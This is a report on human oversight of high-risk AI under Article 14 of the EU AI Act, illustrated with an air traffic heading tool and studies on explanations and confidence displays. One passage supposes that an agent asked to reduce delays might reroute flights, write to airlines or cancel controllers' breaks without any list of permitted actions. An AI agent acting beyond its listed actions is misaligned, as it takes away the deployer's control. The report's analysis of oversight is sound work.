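# Human oversight of high-risk AI: what overseers must understand and detect, and how this changes the human role

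## What the EU AI Act asks of a human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The idea is older than AI. Pilots watch autopilots, and operators in power stations watch automatic controls. The European Union made human oversight a general legal requirement in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires the developers of AI systems for sensitive uses to build them so that people can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice when they go wrong, and override or stop them.

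Critics of this approach, including specialists in air traffic management, start from human-centred design, in which developers work from the needs, abilities and tasks of a system's users and test it with them. Technology designed this way supports people in their work. The critics argue that under an oversight duty, the machine does the work while a person watches over it and answers for it when something goes wrong. The law's exact wording matters here, and it is more qualified than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests.

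### Systems, organisations and people

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The levels range from uses that the Union bans, such as social scoring, to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned uses. Companies may sell and use them, but the systems must meet technical requirements, including human oversight.

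Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including scoring exams, sorting job applications, rating borrowers for credit and identifying people at a distance by their faces. If a company concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite having a listed use, the high-risk requirements don't apply, but the company must document its assessment before sale and register the system.

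An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

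The duties fall on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It counts as a provider whether or not it charges money, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or an air traffic service, uses the system under its own authority. This report uses "overseers" for the people the Act calls "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

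An overseer can be in the loop or on the loop. An overseer in the loop takes part in each decision, and nothing happens without their approval. When the overseer is on the loop, the system acts by default while the overseer monitors it and may intervene.

An air traffic controller, for example, must keep the aircraft in a block of airspace apart, commonly by five nautical miles horizontally or a thousand feet vertically at cruising height. The controller often does this by giving a pilot a new heading, the compass direction to fly. Suppose an air traffic service buys a tool that predicts flight paths, finds two aircraft that will come too close, and suggests a heading that keeps them apart. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider, the air traffic service is the deployer, and the controller is the overseer.

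If the tool only displays a suggested heading and the controller decides whether to pass it to the pilot, the controller is in the loop. If the tool sends the heading to the cockpit automatically unless the controller blocks it within a few seconds, the controller is on the loop. The controller's job differs between the two cases even if the software is identical. The tool clearly fits the definition of a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. However, Article 14 does not apply to it directly, since aviation law incorporates the Act's requirements separately.

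### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Interface tools are the screens, alerts and controls a person uses to see what the system is doing and act on it. Because the duty concerns design, a provider cannot meet it by selling an opaque system and advising the customer to assign someone to oversee it. The paragraph does not define "effectively" or provide a way to measure it.

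Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as the provider intends and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. A controller who starts to accept headings without looking at the traffic is misusing the tool in a foreseeable way, so the provider has to account for it. Oversight is particularly important under this paragraph where risks persist despite the Act's other technical requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore a late layer of protection against risks that the engineering has not removed. This is a difficult role because the faults that survive good engineering tend to be rare and strange, which makes them hard for people to catch too.

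Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, and can also identify suitable measures for the deployer to carry out. In the air traffic example, the provider could build in a display warning that appears when the tool is working with poor radar data. It could also identify a rule for the air traffic service to apply, such as having controllers handle some of the traffic without the tool every week to keep their skills.

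The provider has to identify both kinds of measures before the system goes on the market. But the paragraph allows "either one or both", so a provider could build in very little and write a long list of things for the customer to do. Only the design duty in paragraph 1 and the requirement that the measures be commensurate with the risk limit this.

Under paragraph 4, the core of the article, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the overseer do five things, lettered (a) to (e).

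| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | The controller with the heading tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation with a view to detecting and addressing anomalies | Know that its predictions become unreliable when pilots steer around thunderstorms; spot a suggestion that turns an aircraft towards other traffic |
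| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Keep checking the suggestions after a month in which every one of them was good |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Know whether the tool has offered the safest heading, the shortest detour or simply the first workable answer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Work without the tool; give the pilot a different heading; cancel one that the tool has already sent |
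| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or halt the system in a safe state | Switch the tool off without leaving aircraft on converging courses that nobody is managing |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" apply to the whole list, so the importance of each of the five abilities depends on the case. A controller who approves each heading relies mostly on points (b), (c) and (d), because the danger is that approval becomes a habit. If the tool sends headings by itself, point (e) and the monitoring half of point (a) matter most. Article 14 uses neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop", and it leaves the choice to the provider and the deployer. For most high-risk systems, having a person on the loop meets the legal requirement, provided that this person can actually do what paragraph 4 describes.

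Point (a) combines two separate abilities, understanding the tool and monitoring it. A controller can learn to understand the tool in a classroom, weeks before the shift, but has to monitor it minute by minute while doing other work. Even a controller who understands the tool very well may miss the moment it fails.

Point (b) is a weak requirement because it concerns only awareness of automation bias, the well-documented tendency to over-rely on automated output, and overseers can be aware of this tendency and still succumb to it. The point does not oblige the provider to show that overseers catch wrong outputs. It singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the heading tool does in its milder form, so the drafters saw that keeping a person in the loop does not remove the problem.

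Under point (d), the overseer must be able to reject the output "in any particular situation". A system that lets a person decline suggestions only with a supervisor's code or after filling in a long form would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Point (e) mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure and adds that the system must halt in a safe state, meaning that stopping it creates no new danger. The first draft did not include the wording about a safe state.

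All five points describe what the provider must make possible. Neither they nor the related provisions on instructions and staffing oblige the overseer to do anything. If the controller overlooks a bad heading, they have not broken Article 14. They could still be held responsible under other rules, such as an employment contract or criminal law, and Article 14 would not protect them.

Paragraph 5 requires people in the loop for one technology, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

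A large exception removes the two-person check for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to a person losing their liberty. Article 26 still prohibits police forces that search recorded material with such a system from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely on the basis of its output, but it sets no minimum number of checkers.

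### Instructions, training and authority

Overseers need to know a system's limits to watch for them. Article 13 therefore requires the provider to supply instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. Where appropriate, they must explain how the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. They must also cover the oversight measures, any technical aids for interpreting the output, and any changes the provider has planned in advance.

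For the heading tool, this would mean reporting how often its suggestions kept aircraft apart in tests and what traffic those tests included. If the provider tested only with airliners in cruise, the air traffic service has to know that before its controllers rely on the tool near a military training area.

Article 13 requires the information to be concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". A deployer is usually an organisation with engineers and lawyers, and the controller at the screen may never read the information. Someone has to turn an accuracy table into a practical understanding of when to distrust a suggestion, but Article 13 does not provide for that step.

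Article 26 fills part of the gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Overseers need competence and training to understand and use the instructions, and authority to use their power to override. A controller whose manager questions every rejected suggestion is not really free to override the tool. The text does not spell out what support includes, but a sensible reading would include enough time, enough colleagues and technical help on call. If an air traffic service doubles the traffic per controller because the tool is so good, controllers lose the attention they need for oversight.

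The rest of Article 26 places duties on the organisation that deploys the system. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and monitor its operation. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace.

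The Act thus treats monitoring both as something the overseer must be able to do and as an obligation of the deployer. In practice, the deployer can find patterns that a single overseer would miss. An air traffic controller may see just one odd suggestion from a tool, and only the air traffic service, which has logs from every shift, can see that the tool goes wrong whenever the wind changes quickly.

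Article 26(3) leaves the deployer largely free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. So although the provider specifies what the overseer needs, the resources the overseer actually gets depend on an employer with its own budget and staffing problems.

### From "fully" to "properly"

Point (a) of paragraph 4, on what overseers must understand, changed several times before it became law, and each version would have put a different burden on providers.

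The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the original proposal for the Act, would have required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. Taken literally, this requirement was impossible to meet. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and even their developers know only the limitations that testing has revealed, so a provider could not have given an overseer a full understanding. The requirement would also have been a problem for companies that buy a system to save human attention, because fully understanding a system takes a lot of attention.

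On 6 December 2022, the Council of the European Union (2022), in which the national governments sit, took up a compromise text that dropped the word "fully" and referred simply to understanding the system's capacities and limitations. Negotiators also wanted to make clear that the technical duty falls on the provider and to keep it from becoming excessive. The new wording was more realistic, but it left open how much understanding is enough, so a half-day course and a year of training could both have met the requirement.

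In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Commission's proposal that used the phrase "sufficiently understand". The understanding must be sufficient for a purpose, which in this article is monitoring and intervention. A training department could start from that purpose and ask which mistakes the tool makes, which of them a controller could notice, and what the controller needs to know to notice them.

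Negotiators from the three institutions then had to reconcile three wordings, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set out in parallel columns. The law as adopted in 2024 requires that overseers be enabled "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. "Fully" and "sufficiently" both concern how much a person understands, while "properly" is closer to a standard for how well they understand it. Read naturally, the standard would be met by a controller with a partial but correct picture of the tool, but not by one who knows many technical details and misjudges when the tool fails. No court has yet interpreted the word, and a judge might well treat it as a synonym for "sufficiently".

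The final text requires overseers to understand only the system's relevant capacities and limitations, while the 2021 proposal covered all of them. This change may prove more important than the replacement of "fully" with "properly". It means that overseers don't need a course in machine learning. In practice, the provider is the first to decide what is relevant, when it writes the instructions for use, so overseers may never learn of a limitation that the provider wrongly considers irrelevant. Article 13 reduces this risk by requiring the provider to disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect accuracy or lead to risks.

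The clause on anomalies changed as well. The 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to monitor the system so that they could detect and address signs of trouble "as soon as possible". The final text keeps the detecting and addressing but drops that phrase. Speed hardly matters in some offices, but it does in air traffic control. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close fifteen nautical miles a minute, so a controller who notices a bad heading when they are thirty nautical miles apart has two minutes until they meet, and less than that to keep the required distance. A provider of a tool for such work must still take speed into account, but this obligation now follows from the general rule that oversight measures must fit the context of use, and no longer from the clause on monitoring.

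Overall, the duty narrowed between 2021 and 2024. Providers can attempt to meet what remains, and authorities can check whether they have, which was hardly true of the earlier requirement of full understanding.

### When the duties begin

Article 14 is law, but it does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

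The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a given type and model before that date may keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private hospital could therefore spend years using a diagnostic system to which Article 14 never applies.

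The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 alone, but it changed some of the law around them:

- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases in which product law, such as the law on medical devices, already gives equivalent or better protection. In those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, and so of Article 14. Article 26 is outside this power, so the deployer's duty to assign competent people stays in place.
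- The general duty on AI literacy has become softer. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems are better placed, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training.

The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. For most products, these standards turn general legal phrases into requirements that engineers can test. Article 14 especially needs them because it sets no detection rate, time limit for intervening or minimum amount of training. When legislators adopted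 the Omnibus in July 2026, they described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed, along with the alternative guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The regulation sets no delivery date for a standard on oversight.

The amended Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Articles 25 and 26, which include the oversight duties of both providers and deployers. But it sets a fixed deadline, 1 August 2027, only for guidelines on how the Act fits together with product law. A provider that starts designing a system now for sale in 2028 has to interpret "effectively" and "properly" itself, and may have to revise the product when an official interpretation appears.

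South Korea has moved faster than the EU, with a framework act on AI that took effect in January 2026. The act requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category close to the EU's high-risk systems, to provide for human management and supervision of it. This requirement is a single item in a list of obligations that also includes risk management and user protection, and the act has no counterpart to the EU's list of five abilities.

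## Understanding what a system can and cannot do

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues note in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that the AI Act does not specify how detailed a provider's information about accuracy and limitations must be. One way to choose the level of detail is to start from the decision the overseer has to make. For example, an air traffic controller who sees a suggested heading must either pass it to the pilot or find another one, so information is useful to the controller if it improves that choice.

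### Four things to understand

The controller needs to know the tool's purpose and its operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the provider designed it to work and has shown that it works. A formation of military jets lies outside the domain of a heading tool that the provider tested only with airliners. The tool may still produce a good heading for the jets, but nobody has measured how often its headings for such formations are good, so the sensible response is to work without it.

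The tool's performance varies within its domain. Wind, traffic density and radar data quality could all affect it, and the controller should know which conditions make the tool better or worse and roughly by how much.

Overseers also need to learn how a system typically fails, because accuracy figures don't show what a wrong suggestion looks like. For example, an air traffic control tool might sometimes suggest turning an aircraft away from one neighbour and towards another, or assume that a pilot will fly straight through a thunderstorm ahead. A controller who has seen both patterns in training knows where on the screen to look for them.

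A course can cover all of this, but not how reliable the tool is at a given moment, which depends on the weather, the state of the data feeds and the software version. The controller has to combine what they learned with current conditions. A good display can help, for example by showing that a radar station has dropped out.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) distinguishes noticing that an AI gives inaccurate suggestions from knowing when it does so. A controller who only notices that the tool is sometimes wrong can become generally wary of it. Knowing when it fails lets the controller doubt particular suggestions and keep using the rest.

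### The storm example

Suppose the heading tool's suggestions keep aircraft the required distance apart 99.5% of the time in ordinary weather, which makes up 95% of cases, and 90% of the time near storms, which make up the other 5%. These figures are invented, but weather does affect the reliability of real tools for resolving air traffic conflicts, as Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* Over 20,000 suggestions, the tool would perform as follows.

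| Weather | Suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,000 | 95 | 0.5% |
| Near storms | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 20,000 | 195 | about 1% |

The tool's average accuracy is 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 99.0%, but slightly more than half of all errors fall in the stormy 5% of cases. A controller who knows only the average will assume every suggestion has a 1% chance of being wrong, which is twice the true risk in ordinary weather and a tenth of the true risk near a storm.

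The difference matters because attention is limited. Suppose controllers have time to recheck one suggestion in twenty from scratch. Rechecking the suggestions near storms would cover 100 of the 195 wrong ones, whereas a random selection of the same size would cover about ten.

The average also depends on the weather where the tool is used. In a region where storms affect 20% of cases, the same tool would be right only 97.6% of the time. A provider that tested in a calm climate could report an accurate average that misleads a customer in a stormy one. Article 13 covers this case if the provider knows about the storm problem or could have foreseen it.

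### Behaviour and mechanism

Knowing that the tool fails near storms is behavioural understanding, which concerns what a system does and in which circumstances. Mechanistic understanding concerns how the system produces its output, such as the rules it applies or the calculations it runs. The phrase "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" points to behaviour, because capacities and limitations are what a system can and can't do. A controller can understand them accurately without knowing any of the code.

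Overseers still benefit from knowing something about how a system works, because no list of failures is complete. A controller who knows that the tool receives no weather data can predict trouble around a cloud of volcanic ash, even if the instructions mention only storms.

An experiment with simulated ships gives some support for teaching overseers what a system can and cannot do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students tried to avoid collisions using an aid that recommended turns. They had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. The aid in an earlier study had ignored this rule, but the new version took it into account, and the researchers told the students so beforehand. These students followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time, compared with 66% for turn advice in the earlier study, and followed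 wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. Because these were separate studies and the aid changed along with the instructions, the explanation may account for only part of the difference.

Air traffic controllers seem to judge software mainly by how it handles traffic. In Project Bluebird, the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are building software agents that control simulated airspace. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which controllers thought aloud while watching two of these agents. A display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers could see that Hawk, a rule-based agent, was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The difference in speed was 12 knots,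 which one controller called "basically nothing".

The other agent, Falcon, optimises plans for many aircraft at once and can show these plans on screen. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found Falcon harder to interpret than Hawk. These preliminary findings from observation sessions suggest that more information about a complex system can give its user more to interpret, but they don't show whether the displays help controllers catch errors.

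*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay that lets instructors and controllers follow, step by step, how the agent classified a conflict and which strategy it chose. The developers consider this detail essential for validating the agent and building trust, but an unnecessary burden during routine operations. If information is divided this way, engineers and instructors need to understand a good deal about how the tool works internally, while the overseer on shift needs an accurate picture of how it behaves and a rough idea of what data it uses and what it prioritises. This division is also the most plausible reading of "properly".

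### The opacity objection

Many modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using very many numerical weights set during training. Nobody can tell from the weights why the system gave one aircraft a heading of 240 degrees and another 250. Critics can therefore object that Article 14 requires something impossible. If oversight requires understanding, and even the developers don't understand the network, then the overseer can't provide real oversight.

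The usual reply is that people safely supervise many things they can't explain, because understanding how something behaves can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew what it treated, what dose to give and which patients should avoid it. Similarly, an instructor supervises a trainee controller without knowing what goes on in the trainee's brain.

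An overseer can rely on a track record only if past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour. It is for aspirin, because human bodies respond to the drug in much the same way from one decade to the next. An instructor overseeing a trainee has made most of the same mistakes and recognises them early. A neural network, however, can fail on a case that looks easy to a person, or because of a change in the input that a person wouldn't notice. Its track record is therefore useful only inside the operational domain, where the provider has tested the system under the conditions that matter. Outside it, the overseer has neither a track record nor a mechanism to reason from. The boundary of the domain may be the most important thing for the overseer of an opaque system to know, though some boundaries are hard to detect from a desk.

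*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 survey of medical AI, warns that most methods for explaining a system's outputs make the system seem more interpretable than it is. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without describing what produced the output. Calero Valdez and colleagues also expect that requiring explanations will not be enough, because users can be convinced by a system they don't understand.

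### Experiments on explanations

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To measure it, researchers need to know how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. A display that only makes people agree more will raise the first rate and lower the second. If most of the advice is correct, overall accuracy will still rise, so the display will seem to work even though people accept more incorrect advice.

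Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. People accepted 74.6% of the right advice when it came with written explanations, compared with 69.9% when it didn't. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

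Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical details. This made them more likely to accept correct advice, by a similar amount, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. People became more willing to follow the advice when the two verdicts agreed, although it was no more accurate in those cases.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations persuaded 76.7% of participants without AI experience who had first disagreed with the AI to switch to its answer when it was right, and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience were more discerning, at 51.1% and 36.9%. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI that predicted incomes and reoffending.

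*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result, though it depends on the task. In the first study, 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a second study with 100 people, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

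The third study used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 80 people in four groups and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors. People who also saw an explanation written by a language model corrected 47.5%, and they accepted more of the right answers too. They got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

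A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check the steps of a written argument against the logic question, while a verbal explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

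For the heading tool, this favours explanations that a controller can check against the radar picture, such as "passes six miles behind the aircraft from the north". A fluent paragraph on why the heading is safe may make the suggestion more persuasive without helping the controller check it.

### Experiments on confidence displays

A confidence display shows the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It could in principle show how reliable the tool is at that moment, which the average in the storm example leaves out. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots using an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many reported always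 disagreeing with low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate and the students knew what they meant, but the labels did not make them better overall at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice labeled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of the wrong advice labeled "highly confident", so accurate labels made the aid's most confident mistakes harder to catch.

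The students did become more accurate when a fuller display showed how the aid had calculated its scores. Among those without confidence labels, acceptance of right advice rose from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Whether a fuller display helps people reject wrong advice seems to depend on the aid's reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned beforehand how the aid typically failed. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was fairly unreliable, but did not eliminate their over-reliance when it was highly reliable. This is discouraging for aviation, because an air traffic service is unlikely to buy a tool that is often wrong.

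Pharmer and colleagues tested the effect of showing an aid's confidence in a second ship experiment with 56 students. As in the storm example, the aid's errors were concentrated in one group of cases. It was wrong in about 41% of the hardest encounters and in none of the easiest. Students who saw its confidence followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. The displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%, so the display greatly understated how much the risk of error varied.

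A well-designed display of an AI's uncertainty may not help if the person has no better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed what people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Displays can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one structured way of showing a language model's uncertainty led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

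Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and the aids were wrong far more often than a certified air traffic tool would be. Experienced controllers have more knowledge to test a suggestion against, but they would also see fewer errors to learn from. On this evidence, a provider can't assume that an explanation or a confidence figure gives overseers the understanding that Article 14 requires. It would have to measure whether overseers reject wrong outputs more often when given one.

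### A system better than its overseer

When a system is usually better than the person watching it, that person's interventions can make results worse. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Even the group with the most information judged only 66.9% of the cars correctly, while accepting every recommendation would have been correct for 75%. Professionals also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

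A system that is better on average may still need an overseer, because it may be poor in some conditions. Suppose a controller rejects 80% of the heading tool's wrong suggestions and 2% of its good ones. In ordinary weather, the controller will reject 76 wrong suggestions and 378 good ones, so only about one rejection in six is justified. Near storms, the same controller will reject 80 wrong suggestions and 18 good ones, so about four rejections in five are justified. The controller is equally skilled in both cases, and needs to know how the tool's performance varies to judge when to overrule it.

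Cohen and colleagues calculated how results on their visual puzzles would have changed if the AI's answer had been used whenever it was clearly more probable than the AI's second choice, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. Where a single error can be fatal, the higher accuracy might not justify correcting fewer AI errors. Unnecessary rejections also do less harm in air traffic control than in these experiments. Several headings can keep two aircraft apart, so rejecting a good one often means only a longer route or some lost time.

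### A system updated after training

An update can suddenly make a controller's knowledge out of date. Suppose a new version of the heading tool is right 99.8% of the time in ordinary weather but only 85% of the time near storms. Average accuracy rises from 99.03% to 99.06%, so the provider can truthfully announce an improvement, but the tool now makes 50% more errors near storms than before.

Controllers would be slow to discover this by themselves. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an aid whose reliability changed without warning. The students estimated its reliability after every decision, with feedback on whether it had been right. Their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes and never fully caught up.

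*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) found even less adjustment. Its 80 participants used an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% in steps or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust did not follow these changes in either group, although participants learned the right answer after each of 300 trials. Those who started with the aid at 100% reliability trusted it more throughout.

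People can learn to read a system's signals in simpler conditions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants who got immediate feedback learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose confidence was highest when it was most often wrong. Controllers rarely get such feedback, because they usually don't find out whether a heading they rejected would have worked. The provider therefore has to report changes in behaviour for each condition, and the air traffic service has to pass them on to controllers before the new version goes live. Article 13 already covers planned changes, but a drop in accuracy near storms would probably not be one of them.

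### A system without a list of behaviours

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, responds to almost any request in words, and an agent built on such a model can also act. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, describe agentic systems as able to plan, use other software and carry out multi-step tasks with varying degrees of autonomy. They argue that overseeing medical AI requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence.

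That competence seems very hard to acquire for an agent with an open-ended task. Suppose an air traffic service gives an agent access to flight plans, staff rosters and the message system, and asks it to reduce delays. It might reroute a flight, write to an airline or cancel a controller's break. Nobody has listed the possible actions, so nobody can measure how often each goes wrong or under which conditions. The operational domain has no clear boundary, and past failures may be of little help in predicting the next one.

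The deployer can reduce the problem by narrowing the task. If the agent may only draft new routes for flights that have not yet departed, the service can test it on thousands of past flights, record its typical errors and teach the people who approve the drafts about them. These overseers can then understand how the underlying model behaves on this task, though not everything it can do.

For some tasks, an overseer can instead check each output thoroughly without understanding the system. This works for a short letter to an airline, which takes a minute to read, but not for a plan covering two hundred flights, which may take longer to check than to write. If the deployer can neither narrow the task nor have someone check the results, nobody can properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, even with longer instructions for use.

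## Noticing when a system goes wrong

A controller can know exactly how the heading tool tends to fail and still miss a bad heading on a busy afternoon. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The article as published by the European Commission doesn't define any of these terms. They overlap in ordinary use, but they refer to different kinds of problems, which people notice in different ways.

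### Anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance

An anomaly is a departure from the usual pattern. If the heading tool normally suggests turns of ten to twenty degrees, a suggested turn of seventy is an anomaly, though it may be the best turn available. A dysfunction is a failure to work as designed, for example when the radar feed stops and the tool goes on calculating from old positions. Unexpected performance is harder to see, because the tool may work as designed and produce no odd headings, yet still do worse in some conditions than expected from the provider's figures.

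The 2021 proposal, as reproduced in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required slightly less, namely that overseers be able to detect "signs of" such trouble. The final text dropped those two words, though they described the controller's position well, because a screen shows only signs and the controller has to judge whether there is a fault behind them.

Overseers can spot some faults from the information already in front of them. An air traffic controller using a tool that suggests headings knows that 400 degrees is impossible because a compass has only 360, and can see on the radar screen when a suggested turn leads towards another aircraft. Overseers need independent information to detect other faults. If the tool calculates a heading from a wrong wind reading, the heading will still look plausible, and paying closer attention won't help the controller find the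 error. The controller needs a pilot's report of the actual wind or a second data source.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, overseers must be able to detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. Useful cues include a mismatch between the system's output and a valid external benchmark, or signs that the system is working in conditions its training did not cover. If a provider's design hides these cues, delays them or scatters them over several screens, even an attentive overseer will miss faults.

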